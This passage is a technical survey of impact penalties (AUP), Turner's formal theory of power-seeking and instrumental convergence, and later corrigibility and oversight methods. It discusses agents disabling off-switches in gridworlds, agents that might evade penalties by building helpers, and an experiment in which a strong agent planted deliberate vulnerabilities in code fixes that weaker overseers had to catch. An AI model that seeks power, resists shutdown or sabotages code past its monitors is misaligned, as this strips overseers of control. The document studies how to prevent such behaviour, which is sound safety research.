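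The effect of giving a switched-off robot a value of 0 depends on the range of the other rewards, even though 0 seems natural for a robot that can no longer do anything. If rewards ran from −1/2 to 1/2, the robot's average value when on would be 0.25, and the average gain from disabling the switch would be the same as under POWER. Shutdown lost the robot so much value in the gridworlds partly because 0 was the lowest reward any state could have. POWER avoids this dependence because adding a constant to every reward also changes the reward for being off.

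In the gridworlds, reaching the goal cell ended the episode, which is why no agent with λ above 1 finished its task. If the final state had received a random reward that continued forever, the average penalty for finishing in a world with many other options would have been about half of SCALE. The cut-off for λ would then have been around 2 and would have varied with the goals drawn.

The new treatment of shutdown is clearly better for studying instrumental convergence. When "off" is worth 0 and every other reward is positive, an agent has reason to stay on under every goal because the designers made shutdown the worst outcome. If "off" instead has a random reward like any other state, any general preference for staying on comes from the number of alternatives and does not depend on survival being rewarded for its own sake.

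## Penalties redesigned around power, 2020–2026

If AUP works because it discourages an agent from changing its power, a penalty aimed directly at power might work better. Turner pursued this idea in a series of online posts in early 2020. His new penalty used no random goals and no longer discouraged the agent from losing ability. Meanwhile, Turner and colleagues tested a penalty closer to the original AUP in much larger simulated worlds.

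### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner called an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. Some events, such as an asteroid strike, are catastrophes for nearly everyone, whatever they want. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture links such events to power: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Roughly, a goal is unaligned if an agent can pursue it perfectly without doing what people want.

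The argument has two parts. First, people's long-term prospects stay fairly good as long as they keep control over the future, because with time and resources they can rebuild much of what they lose. Second, an agent usually has a reason to take that control only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its goal. Turner allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to cause harm, or an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. He put the probability that the conjecture is true at 70%.

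If the conjecture is true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has little incentive to cause a catastrophe. Turner therefore proposed that an agent should pursue its task without gaining power. Under this rule, an agent that makes paperclips could make its production line more efficient, but it couldn't copy itself or build many factories. The rule contains no information about what people value. It would also stop a well-meaning agent from doing anything that requires great power, such as preventing others from building dangerous AI.

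Krakovna doubted the conjecture because pandemics, accidental nuclear wars and extreme climate change can happen without anyone taking over the world. In Krakovna's example, an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory lets one escape. The pandemic could kill nearly everyone without making the AI better at designing viruses, so a penalty on gaining power would not discourage the AI from causing it. Such a penalty removes one reason for causing a catastrophe but gives the agent no reason to avoid causing one by accident.

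### Monitoring the agent's own goal

Turner thought a very capable agent could too easily get around random auxiliary goals. It might find a plan that greatly increases its ability to pursue its own goal but leaves its measured ability to pursue the auxiliary goals unchanged. Because agents usually seek power to pursue their own goals, Turner returned to the 2018 idea of measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own goal instead. The agent is then penalized for becoming better at its task, although Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it might still evade the penalty by building a helper that restricts the agent itself.

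This required several changes to the formula. The penalty ignores the immediate reward, so the agent can still collect reward for its work. It counts only increases in ability, because an agent that uses up an opportunity to finish its task hasn't gained power. Turner also replaced SCALE, which makes the penalty smaller as the agent becomes more powerful, with the value that the agent would lose by waiting for one step. For actions with certain results, the penalty is

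$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(V^*_R(s_a)-V^*_R(s_\varnothing),\,0\bigr)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *R* is the agent's own reward function, *s*ₐ is the state after the action and *s*∅ is the state after waiting. If waiting is already the best action, the denominator is zero and the agent simply waits.

Turner tried this in the off-switch level. The earlier model-free agent disabled the switch whenever λ was at most 1, whereas the new agent did so only when λ was at most 0.125. The lower threshold doesn't show that the penalty distinguishes gaining power from walking towards a goal, because the penalty would produce roughly the same threshold in an empty corridor. Suppose the goal is nine moves away and the agent earns a reward of 1 for the last move. Each of the first eight moves brings the agent one step closer, and the value it gains over waiting is almost exactly the value it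 would lose by waiting. The fraction is therefore about 1, and the penalty for each of these moves is about λ. The eight penalties add up to about 8λ, which exceeds the reward once λ is above roughly one-eighth, so the agent stays where it is.

Rohin Shah had a more general form of this worry, which was that becoming more able to achieve a goal is nearly the same as making progress towards it, except when an action earns reward immediately. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager who has to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah replied that this sounds clear only because everyone has a rough idea of what production capacity is, and that it is less clear whether repairing a machine, making staff work longer hours or finding better steel would count as increasing it.

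Krakovna thought that an agent with this penalty would either do nothing or just optimise its reward, depending on λ. She also argued that the agent couldn't avoid ordinary side effects even in principle. If its reward function doesn't depend on vases, breaking one doesn't change its ability to earn reward, whereas random goals might have depended on the vase. Turner agreed that the new penalty was unsuitable for ordinary side effects, but expected a sufficiently intelligent system to avoid breaking vases as long as people could correct it. Turner gave a 65% chance that, for systems more capable than humans, penalising gains in the agent's ability to pursue its own goal is better than monitoring other goals.

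### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

The larger experiments used SafeLife, a test suite that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

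The gridworld method could not work in SafeLife, which has billions of states. A uniformly random goal could give the highest reward to any of them. Neighbouring states would have unrelated rewards, so the agent could not use what it learned about one state to predict the reward of the next.

Turner and colleagues built the auxiliary goal from compressed images of the game. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images. The researchers used these to train a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network (the encoder) compresses each image and another tries to reconstruct it. In the main experiments, the encoder reduced each image to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Another network then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. In the final 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its task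 with a penalty for changing how much auxiliary reward it could obtain. The researchers raised the penalty's weight, λ, gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start may learn to do nothing.

They compared AUP with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the same learning algorithm without a penalty. For most tasks, they generated four sets of eight levels, trained five agents on each set and tested each agent on the levels it had trained on.

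| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building grey patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the levels without random events, where changed cells are a good guide to damage, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

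Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's higher reward to its treatment of reversible changes, such as moving a crate that the agent can put back. In an appendix, they proved that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most *k* steps, the optimal value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this difference is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, 8.75 for one that takes ten, and up to 33 for an irreversible change.

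The size of the improvement varied. In a further set of runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the earlier runs. Judging by the appendix data, the results probably depended on which levels the program happened to generate. When every training episode used a new level, an encoder that produced 16 numbers reduced side effects by about a fifth without lowering the reward.

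### Power or access to states

In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner took these results as evidence that AUP preserves something more general than access to states. If AUP only preserved access to states, Turner argued, a larger world would require more auxiliary goals to cover them all, yet one goal was enough in a world with billions of states. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying patterns lowers the optimal value of many goals at once, so the loss shows up in the value of almost any single goal.

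But the view based on access to states doesn't imply that a larger world requires more goals. An action that puts half of all states out of reach is as likely to affect a uniformly random goal in a world of 20 billion states as in the crate room. More goals are needed only to detect actions that remove a small share of the states. The proof about reversible changes also fits this view well, because its limit depends on how quickly the agent can get from one state to another.

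The auxiliary goal was also less random than those in the gridworlds. Training adapts the encoder to differences between images of these levels, so its output may well reflect the patterns that the agent can damage. Turner and colleagues tested a simpler alternative that gave random weights to the pixels of a reduced image. It nearly halved PPO's side effects when yellow cells appeared at random, but reduced them only slightly on the other tasks. The choice of auxiliary goal therefore matters more than Turner's idea of power as a common currency suggests, although the two versions may also have differed in how easy they were to learn.

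Varying the number of goals produced a stranger result:

| Number of auxiliary goals | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 1.27 | 0.2 |

With four goals, the agent lost most of its reward and caused nearly as many side effects as PPO. With eight, it hardly accomplished anything. This surprised Turner and colleagues because adding goals had helped in the gridworlds.

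However, the experiment doesn't seem to have tested the effect of adding different goals. According to the paper, these runs used an encoder with a single output, which makes every auxiliary reward either that output or a positive multiple of it. The additional goals would then have been copies of the first, with separately trained networks to estimate their values. The decline is probably better evidence about training those networks than about how many different goals AUP needs.

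Turner and colleagues also noticed that the AUP agent learned its task faster than PPO once the penalty was in place. They suggested that the penalty might act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards its task. Designers usually need to know the task to create such a signal, so if they were right, this would be another sign that the auxiliary goal contained useful information. The experiments show that AUP can reduce side effects in a complicated world, but not that it does so by measuring power.

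### Damage far from the agent

In SafeLife, the agent can directly change only the cells around it and sees a 25-by-25-cell square centred on itself. Damage usually begins nearby, where it can affect what the agent is able to do next. In June 2021 Turner added a warning to the 2020 post that AUP would probably have problems when an agent isn't physically close to the things it affects. A program that harms people on the other side of the world may be just as able to pursue its auxiliary goals afterwards.

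Turner had earlier considered this focus on the agent's surroundings an advantage. If an agent somehow rearranged stars it could never reach, the physical change would be enormous but wouldn't affect anyone's plans, and AUP wouldn't penalize it. But AUP also doesn't penalize distant changes that do matter to people, as long as they don't affect what the agent can do.

### Tasks the agent may receive later

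*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) justifies auxiliary goals without relying on power. It argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. In the paper's method, each auxiliary goal is a task the agent might receive next, and the agent earns extra reward for remaining able to complete it. The paper uses a very simple set of future tasks, in which every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

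This extra reward initially gave the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In a restaurant with a conveyor belt, the agent took a dish of sushi before a customer could eat it, because tasks involving the sushi would otherwise become impossible. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing since the start. If every action has a certain result, the reward for future tasks is proportional to

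$$\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}$$

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it and *n′*ᵢ is the number the imaginary agent needs. If the agent needs three steps and the imaginary agent needs five, the reward for that task is based on five, which gives 0.59 when γ is 0.9. If either can't complete the task, the reward is zero, so the agent gets no reward for saving the sushi.

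The exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference in every gridworld where the researchers could run it. It ran out of memory in a level with three boxes, where a neural-network approximation reduced side effects from three per episode to about one.

Unlike AUP, the method does not penalize the agent for becoming more capable than the imaginary agent, though it gives no extra reward for this either. Suppose the agent will be off unless it disables its off-switch. The imaginary agent is off and can't complete any task, so the real agent gets zero reward for future tasks whether or not it disables the switch. Its choice then depends only on the reward for its current task. In worlds without chance, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which had already failed Turner's off-switch test. Considering future tasks therefore gives a reason for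 an agent to preserve its abilities, but no reason to stop it from gaining more.

But it does suggest a better way to choose auxiliary goals than drawing them at random. If the goals stand for tasks that people may want done, designers can try to learn which tasks are likely. Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning this from human feedback. Designers who did so would give up Turner's aim of measuring impact without information about human values.

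AUP and the future tasks method both track what the agent can do, even when the concern is harm to someone else. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes this limitation and instead uses a constraint based on harm to the affected party.

### Later versions for corrigibility and oversight

Later researchers have mostly kept AUP's comparison with inaction and changed what it compares. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines different reward functions and estimates how each action would affect their Q-values. The method averages only the decreases relative to doing nothing for one step, so it is designed to prevent damage and doesn't discourage the agent from gaining power.

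Formal research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, also uses AUP. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, July 2025) describes an agent with five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large impacts and doing its task. The fourth uses a version of AUP for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. After each action, it compares what the agent now believes about the world with what it would believe if it had done nothing for one step. For each auxiliary function, it takes the absolute difference between the expected values under these two sets of beliefs.

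However, this penalty applies the auxiliary functions directly to the possible states instead of using Q-values, so it measures an ability only if the designers choose a function that describes one. Nayebi suggests functions that measure whether the agent's values have stayed the same and whether something in its surroundings could switch it off on the next step. These are deliberate choices, unlike the random goals of 2019, but the proofs don't depend on any particular choice. In the single-decision version of the problem, the top priority already makes the agent wait for human approval, so its deference doesn't depend on AUP, which is a lower-ranked safeguard.

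*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati released in May 2026, moves further from the original. Besides the missing guarantee and the lack of a principled way to set λ, Overman and Bayati criticise AUP because designers have to calculate optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal. This is impractical for an AI agent that writes software. They replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other programs that rate actions. The penalty for an action *a* is

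$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|$$

where *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i* and *a*₀ is a cautious default action. The formula has the same structure as AUP's penalty without SCALE. It even keeps the absolute value, so an action incurs a penalty if the overseers like it better than the default. In AUP, the absolute value discouraged gains in power. A higher rating from an overseer is not a gain in power, so that justification no longer applies.

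Their method also adjusts λ while the agent is working. The designers choose an acceptable rate of harmful actions, and λ rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each safe one. If the target is 5%, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 safe ones lower it. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harmful actions will not exceed the target, provided that the default action is always harmless, every other action receives some penalty, and the system learns whether each chosen action caused harm.

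In one experiment, a strong AI agent proposed several fixes for real software faults, and its most thorough fix contained a deliberate vulnerability about half the time. Ten calls to a weaker model served as the overseers. With a target of 5%, 5.0% of the chosen fixes contained a vulnerability, compared with 55% without oversight. However, the share of faults repaired fell from 29% to 14%, only slightly above the 12% achieved by always choosing the default. The method also kept ethical violations close to the target rates in text-based games. In a gridworld where the danger changed with the seasons, it caused less harm in summer than AUP with a fixed λ, but in winter it explored more and caused more harm.

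These results support AUP's method of combining many imperfect signals into one penalty, but they provide no evidence about power because the overseers don't measure what the agent can do. The guarantee also concerns an average rate of harm over a long period. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes their method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, which were the main reason for Turner's 2020 redesign.

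## Which goals to average over, from uniform draws to relabelled distributions

Later penalties mostly used chosen goals instead of random ones. The research on power kept the random goals, so it needed a justification for drawing them from a particular distribution. The gridworld experiments never needed one.

Drawing each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution was a natural choice for a penalty. It treats all states alike, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much crates or vases matter, and the uniform distribution carries the least information of any distribution over the same range of rewards. If the resulting goals detect side effects poorly, the designer will find out when the agent breaks things in testing.

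In a claim about what agents tend to do, the same distribution describes what the agents want, and independence becomes a strong assumption. It means that we can't use how much an agent values coffee in a blue cup to predict how much it values coffee in a green one. Turner and colleagues suspected that their results would hold under more plausible goals, for example if an agent is rewarded whenever it cleans a room, creates a vaccine or makes coffee, none of which it can do while switched off. They left the general case to future work.

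### Skewed rewards

Even when rewards are independent, the shape of their distribution can affect whether instrumental convergence occurs. The January 2020 paper describes an environment where it occurs under a skewed distribution but not under the uniform one.

The same thing happens in a very small world. An agent can enter a dead end and stay there, or walk through a corridor into a room and stay there. Neither route offers any further choice, so both have the lowest possible POWER. If γ is 0.5, the dead end is worth one random reward per step, and the corridor route is worth the average of two. With uniform rewards, the dead end is better than the corridor route for exactly half of all goals, because both values are spread symmetrically around 1/2.

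Now suppose that the probability of a reward being below *x* is *x*², which makes high rewards more common than low ones. The dead end is then better for 19/36 of goals, or about 53%. This distribution has a median of 0.71 and a mean of 0.67. Averaging two draws pulls the result towards the mean, so a single draw is higher than the average of two more than half the time.

Turner used the same skew in the earlier counterexample, in which an agent chooses between a dead end and a path to two final states. With γ at 0.12, the dead end is at least as good when

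$$x\;\ge\;0.88\,a+0.1056\,b+0.0144\,\max(c,d)$$

where *x* is the reward of the dead end, *a* and *b* are the rewards of the two states along the path, and *c* and *d* are those of the final states. Turner put the share of goals that favour the dead end at about 91%, but this inequality gives about 51%. A share as high as 91% isn't possible here, because the first state on the path accounts for 88% of the path's value, so the agent is nearly comparing two draws from the same distribution. With uniform rewards, the share is 49.8%. The skew therefore does reverse the majority, but only just. That is enough for the counterexample, since Turner and colleagues state only that the dead end is more likely to be optimal.

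### Goals that favour shutdown

If rewards need not be IID, the average reward may differ from state to state, so the final version of the definition subtracts the current state's own reward under each goal instead of one common mean:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

With IID rewards, this gives the same number as before. But suppose the distribution contains only one goal, which gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. An agent that is already off has an optimal value of 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the current reward of 1 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives a POWER of 1, the highest possible. An agent that can never switch off has a POWER of 0, however many rooms it can visit.

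The agent that is off has what it wants, but then there is no general sense in which shutdown reduces an agent's power. Turner spent about half a year looking for a way to extend the results to arbitrary distributions. The solution was to relabel states, as in the proofs of the IID theorems.

### One room on the left, two on the right

Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door opens into a corridor that leads to one room, and the right door opens into a corridor that leads to two. The agent must stay in whichever room it enters. Let γ be close enough to 1 that only the final room matters.

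Take any goal that gives the three rooms different rewards, for example 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the rooms:

| Left room | First right room | Second right room | Better door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Left |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Right |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Right |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Right |

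The right door wins four times out of six. The actual numbers don't matter, as long as they differ.

A goal's orbit is the set of all goals obtained by relabelling the states in this way. Strictly, the relabelling also includes the two corridors and the starting point. If the six states all have different rewards, the orbit contains 720 goals. The right door is better for 480 of them and the left door for 240.

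A distribution over goals has an orbit too. Each member of the orbit comes from applying one relabelling to every goal in the distribution while leaving the goals' probabilities unchanged. To compare two actions, Turner and colleagues count the members under which each action is more likely to be optimal, leaving out ties. "Most" distributions favour an action if its count is at least as high as its rival's in every orbit. The same kind of count can show which of two states has more POWER, provided that the rewards are bounded, so that the averages exist.

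The new claim includes the old one. Relabelling the states leaves an IID distribution unchanged, because each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Its orbit therefore has only one member, and the new claim gives the same result as the earlier theorem. The new claim also covers a distribution that contains only one known goal. If that goal rewards only the left room, the left door is better for it, but the right door is better for two of the three goals in its orbit, since each of those rewards one of the two right-hand rooms.

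Turner compared the improvement to Minesweeper, in which a player has to avoid hidden mines. The earlier theorems were like learning that at least half of the tiles hide mines. A player could still hope that all the mines were on the right and click only on the left. The new result is like learning that for every tile, either it or its mirror image hides a mine. Similarly, no orbit consists entirely of goals that favour having fewer options.

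### The theorem on keeping options open

The theorem compares two actions, *a* and *a′*, in the same state *s*. It requires the futures available after *a* to contain a copy of those available after *a′*, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every future available after *a′* into one available after *a*. In the example, one can swap the two corridors and swap the left room with the first right-hand room.

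The theorem has two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- Most distributions make *a* at least as likely to be optimal as *a′*, provided that the agent can't reach any of the states involved by taking some third action in *s*.
- Most bounded distributions give the agent at least as much POWER, on average, after *a* as after *a′*, provided that it can't return to *s* after taking *a′*.

Both claims hold at every discount factor γ. If *a* offers an extra future that is the single best for some goal, as the second right-hand room does, the reverse claims are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

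The proof for a single goal takes one line. Let *R* be a goal for which the left door is strictly better, and let φ*R* be the same goal after the swap. Write *V*₁ for the value of going through the right door to the first room. Then

$$V_{\text{right}}(\phi R)\ge V_{1}(\phi R)=V_{\text{left}}(R)>V_{\text{right}}(R)\ge V_{1}(R)=V_{\text{left}}(\phi R)$$

The swap turns every goal that favours the left door into one that favours the right door. It never turns two different goals into the same one, so at least as many goals favour the right door as the left.

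One swap guarantees only that at least as many relabellings favour the right door as the left. In the example, the right door has a larger advantage when γ is close to 1, because the left room can also trade places with the second right-hand room. This gives two relabellings that favour the right door for each one that favours the left. Turner conjectured that the majority's share would approach 1 as the number of options grew.

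The copy condition excludes the earlier counterexample of the garden and the hall. Going through the garden delays the agent's arrival in the hall's rooms by one step, and relabelling the states can't remove that delay.

Turner thought this reasoning might also help explain why one auxiliary goal was enough in SafeLife. Any goal that favours destroying a particular green pattern can be relabelled as one that favours preserving it, but no single relabelling turns every goal that favours preserving the pattern into one that favours destroying it. The explanation relied on further conjectures, and it treats all relabellings alike, although the SafeLife goal was not drawn at random from an orbit.

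### Which relabellings are plausible

The theorem counts every member of an orbit equally, but designers may be far more likely to produce some members than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, and philosophers later objected to counting goals this way at all.

For example, suppose we are 90% sure that an agent wants only to be in the left room, and give each of the two right-hand rooms 5%. Relabelling the rooms produces two other distributions, each with the 90% on a different right-hand room. The agent would probably go right under two of these three distributions, but the third is our actual belief, so we should still expect it to go left. The theorem shows that we need specific information about the agent's goal to expect this, but not that we lack it.

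Real goals are also much more regular than most of their relabellings. A football-playing program earns points for touchdowns. A random relabelling might reward one touchdown, ignore an almost identical one and give full reward to an arrangement of players in midfield. No one would write such a goal, and describing it would take a long list of exceptions.

Turner made two attempts to deal with this. The first assumes that simple goals are more likely, with a probability that halves for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes them. Given a program for a goal that favours fewer options, one can add a short piece of code that performs the swap. If this takes *c* extra bits, then

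$$P(\text{goal favours more options})\;\ge\;2^{-c}\,P(\text{goal favours fewer options})$$

This means that not all reasonably simple goals are safe, but the bound is weak. With *c* = 10, it allows goals that favour fewer options to be about a thousand times as likely as those that favour more. Turner expected the true ratio to be much less lopsided, because many different swaps would work and the bound counts only one. That remains a guess, since the bound also depends on the programming language, and some languages make particular goals very short to write.

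The second attempt considers goals that depend on a few visible features of a state. Suppose each room in the example contains a shape and a goal can assign values only to shapes. The number of rooms then matters only to the extent that goals can assign them different values. If the three rooms contain a circle, a square and a triangle, the right door is still the better choice for two-thirds of the ways to assign three different values. If both right-hand rooms contain a square, the agent is choosing between a circle and a square, and half of the goals favour each door.

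### A million versions of the same dead end

The number of options also depends on how the modeller describes the world. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner discussed the objection that such descriptions are arbitrary. Someone could describe a dead end as a million different states that look alike to us. Most goals would then favour going there, because the agent would have a million final outcomes to choose from.

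Another version of the objection concerns a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, so the model becomes a tree that branches in the same way at every point. With IID rewards, every state then has the same POWER, although the unread blog has changed nothing important in the student's life.

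Turner once accepted this objection but later decided it was wrong. Engineers who build an agent choose its inputs and the outputs it can produce. In Pac-Man, the inputs might be game screens and the outputs joystick moves. If the next screen depends only on the current screen and the latest move, these choices and the rules of the game determine the whole model. The claim that being caught by the red ghost leads to "5 googolplex" different states is then a factual claim about the agent's inputs, and it implies that a reward function could distinguish all of those endings. If that were true, optimal agents really would tend to run into the ghost, but it is false for an ordinary Pac-Man agent.

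One commenter replied that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the design of the agent. A designer could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more options than death. Turner answered that there need not be one correct design. To predict what future agents will do, a modeller needs beliefs about how the world works, how engineers will build the agents, and which goals agents with that design are likely to have, and once these beliefs are fixed there is nothing left to choose.

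This is a good answer for a particular agent whose inputs are known. It also means details unrelated to power can decide the result. Suppose the left-hand room has a lamp that the agent can set permanently to one of three colours. If the agent's camera shows colour, there are three final outcomes on the left and two on the right, and the left door is best for three-fifths of random goals. With a black-and-white camera that can't distinguish the colours, the right door is best for two-thirds. Krakovna's objection about air molecules was an earlier form of the same problem.

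### Goals over whole histories

If goals can reward entire histories of actions and observations, the tendency to keep options open disappears. Rohin Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else.

Suppose an agent chooses whether to stay on or switch off and then issues two more commands, each with two options. After shutdown, the commands have no effect but still count as part of the history, so four histories are possible after either first choice. Swapping "stay on" with "switch off" turns every goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other, so neither choice has an advantage.

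The result changes if goals can reward only what the agent observes. While the agent is on, each sequence of commands leads to different observations. Once it is off, its screen stays blank whatever commands it gives. Staying on can therefore lead to four possible outcomes and switching off to only one, so with independent rewards, staying on is better for four-fifths of goals.

The commenter who had raised the blog example saw the disappearance as a flaw in the theory. They argued that adding a log of the agent's actions to a complicated world affects nothing else, so it shouldn't make the argument for instrumental convergence stop applying. Turner replied that such a log is unusual because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. With a security camera, a dead agent can no longer affect the recording, so the usual reasons to avoid death return. The commenter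 answered that an agent in a sealed box could still choose what to do, and so still add to the log, while having almost no influence on the world.

Turner's other reply was that the two descriptions come with different random goals. A goal drawn over physical states does not depend on the log, so it still favours avoiding shutdown when carried over to the description that includes the log. The tendency disappears only if one draws a new reward for every combination of physical state and log. Rewards that are independent in the first description are far from independent in the second, because thousands of states that differ only in their logs share a reward.

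Turner expected that the goals people give agents would be structured enough for instrumental convergence to show up in practice, perhaps because simple goals are more likely. The commenter also favoured weighting goals by simplicity, but doubted that simple goals would often depend on the log. Turner thought there were many simple ways to write goals that depend on it.

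## How discounting was carried over and changed

A distribution of goals specifies how much an agent values each state, but not how it weighs present rewards against future ones. Turner changed how he handled discounting several times between 2018 and 2022, which affected both the penalty and the theorems about power.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* used a fixed horizon of *m* steps after the current action. If a utility function simply adds up rewards, every step within the horizon counts equally and later steps don't count. In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues switched to discounting so the agent could learn one value for each state and action instead of a separate value for each number of steps remaining.

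With the default γ of 0.996, the auxiliary goals extended far beyond the end of an episode. An episode lasted at most 20 steps, and the agent couldn't observe how many had passed. Steps after the 20th carry γ²⁰, or about 92%, of the total discount weight. An auxiliary Q-value therefore mostly describes what the agent could do after the episode, which suits a penalty meant to keep the agent useful for later tasks.

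### Why a low γ penalised movement

Turner and colleagues also varied γ for the model-free agent. At low values, the penalty discouraged the agent from moving at all. In Options, the crate level, the agent did best with γ at about 0.996 and got worse as γ approached 1.

The effect on movement follows from the limit on reversible changes that Turner and colleagues proved in their SafeLife paper. With rewards between 0 and 1, a step that takes one step to undo changes no optimal value by more than 1, because an agent in *s* can always move to the neighbouring state *s′* and play perfectly from there:

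$$V^*_R(s')-V^*_R(s)\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\,V^*_R(s')-R(s)\;\le\;1$$

The last step holds because no optimal value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). For other rewards, the limit is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

This limit is the same at every γ, but SCALE grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). With many uniform goals, SCALE is at least 0.5/(1 − γ) per goal, so if waiting leaves the agent where it is, the penalty for a reversible step is at most 2γ(1 − γ) times SCALE. This maximum is 18% of SCALE when γ is 0.9 and 0.8% when γ is 0.996.

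The three-state crate room, with one auxiliary goal for each crate position, shows the effect on both kinds of move:

| γ | Penalty for shifting the crate to the side, as a share of SCALE | Penalty for shoving it into the corner, as a share of SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 69% |
| 0.996 | 0.4% | 67% |

Raising γ mainly lowers the penalty for ordinary movement. The penalty for the shove hardly changes, because the damage lasts for the agent's entire future, however much weight γ gives that future.

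At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty for finishing leaves an agent with 0.33 of its reward of 1. Suppose each step on the way has the same penalty as the shift. With γ at 0.9, the penalties for the first six steps of a seven-step detour around the crate would total 0.40, which is more than the 0.33 left, so the agent would do better to stay put. With γ at 0.996, they would total only 0.016.

Turner and colleagues attributed the decline as γ approaches 1 to how much experience the agent needs to learn the auxiliary Q-values. Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent keeps waiting in a state with a reward of 1. Each update replaces the entry *Q* with 1 + γ*Q*. The entry reaches 95% of its correct value after 29 updates when γ is 0.9, 748 when γ is 0.996 and 2,995 when γ is 0.999. Training lasted at most 120,000 steps, which had to cover every state-action pair. The best γ in Options therefore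 depends partly on the length of training, and would probably have been higher if the agent had known the exact values.

However, a γ very close to 1 also keeps the penalty small for changes that take many steps to undo. If a change takes *k* steps to undo, its penalty is at most 2γ(1 − γᵏ) times SCALE. When *k* is 100, this limit is 66% of SCALE if γ is 0.996 but only 2% if γ is 0.9999.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* treats discounting as a separate design choice and compares a γ of 0.99 with no discounting. This choice can determine whether an agent passes a test. In the ablation, relative reachability failed Offset, the conveyor-belt level, but Turner and colleagues noted that it passes if reachability is undiscounted. This is probably because a robot that has rescued the vase can still reach every state in which the vase is lost by putting it back on the belt, but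 doing so takes a few extra steps. With discounting, this delay counts as a loss, which the robot can avoid by putting the vase back.

### Power for patient and impatient agents

The researchers tuned the discount factor γ as a setting in the gridworlds, while the research on power uses it to describe the agent's time preference. Turner and colleagues let γ take any value from 0 to 1, defined POWER at 0 and 1 as a limit, and proved that POWER varies continuously with γ in between.

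The limit on how much a reversible step can change POWER, 1 − γ times the reward range, follows from the same reasoning:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s')]+\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)$$

AUP keeps the penalty for reversible steps small by dividing by SCALE, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER has the same effect. In the crate room, moving the crate from the centre to the side lowers POWER by only about 0.0005 when γ is 0.996, whereas shoving it into the corner lowers POWER by 0.25 at every γ.

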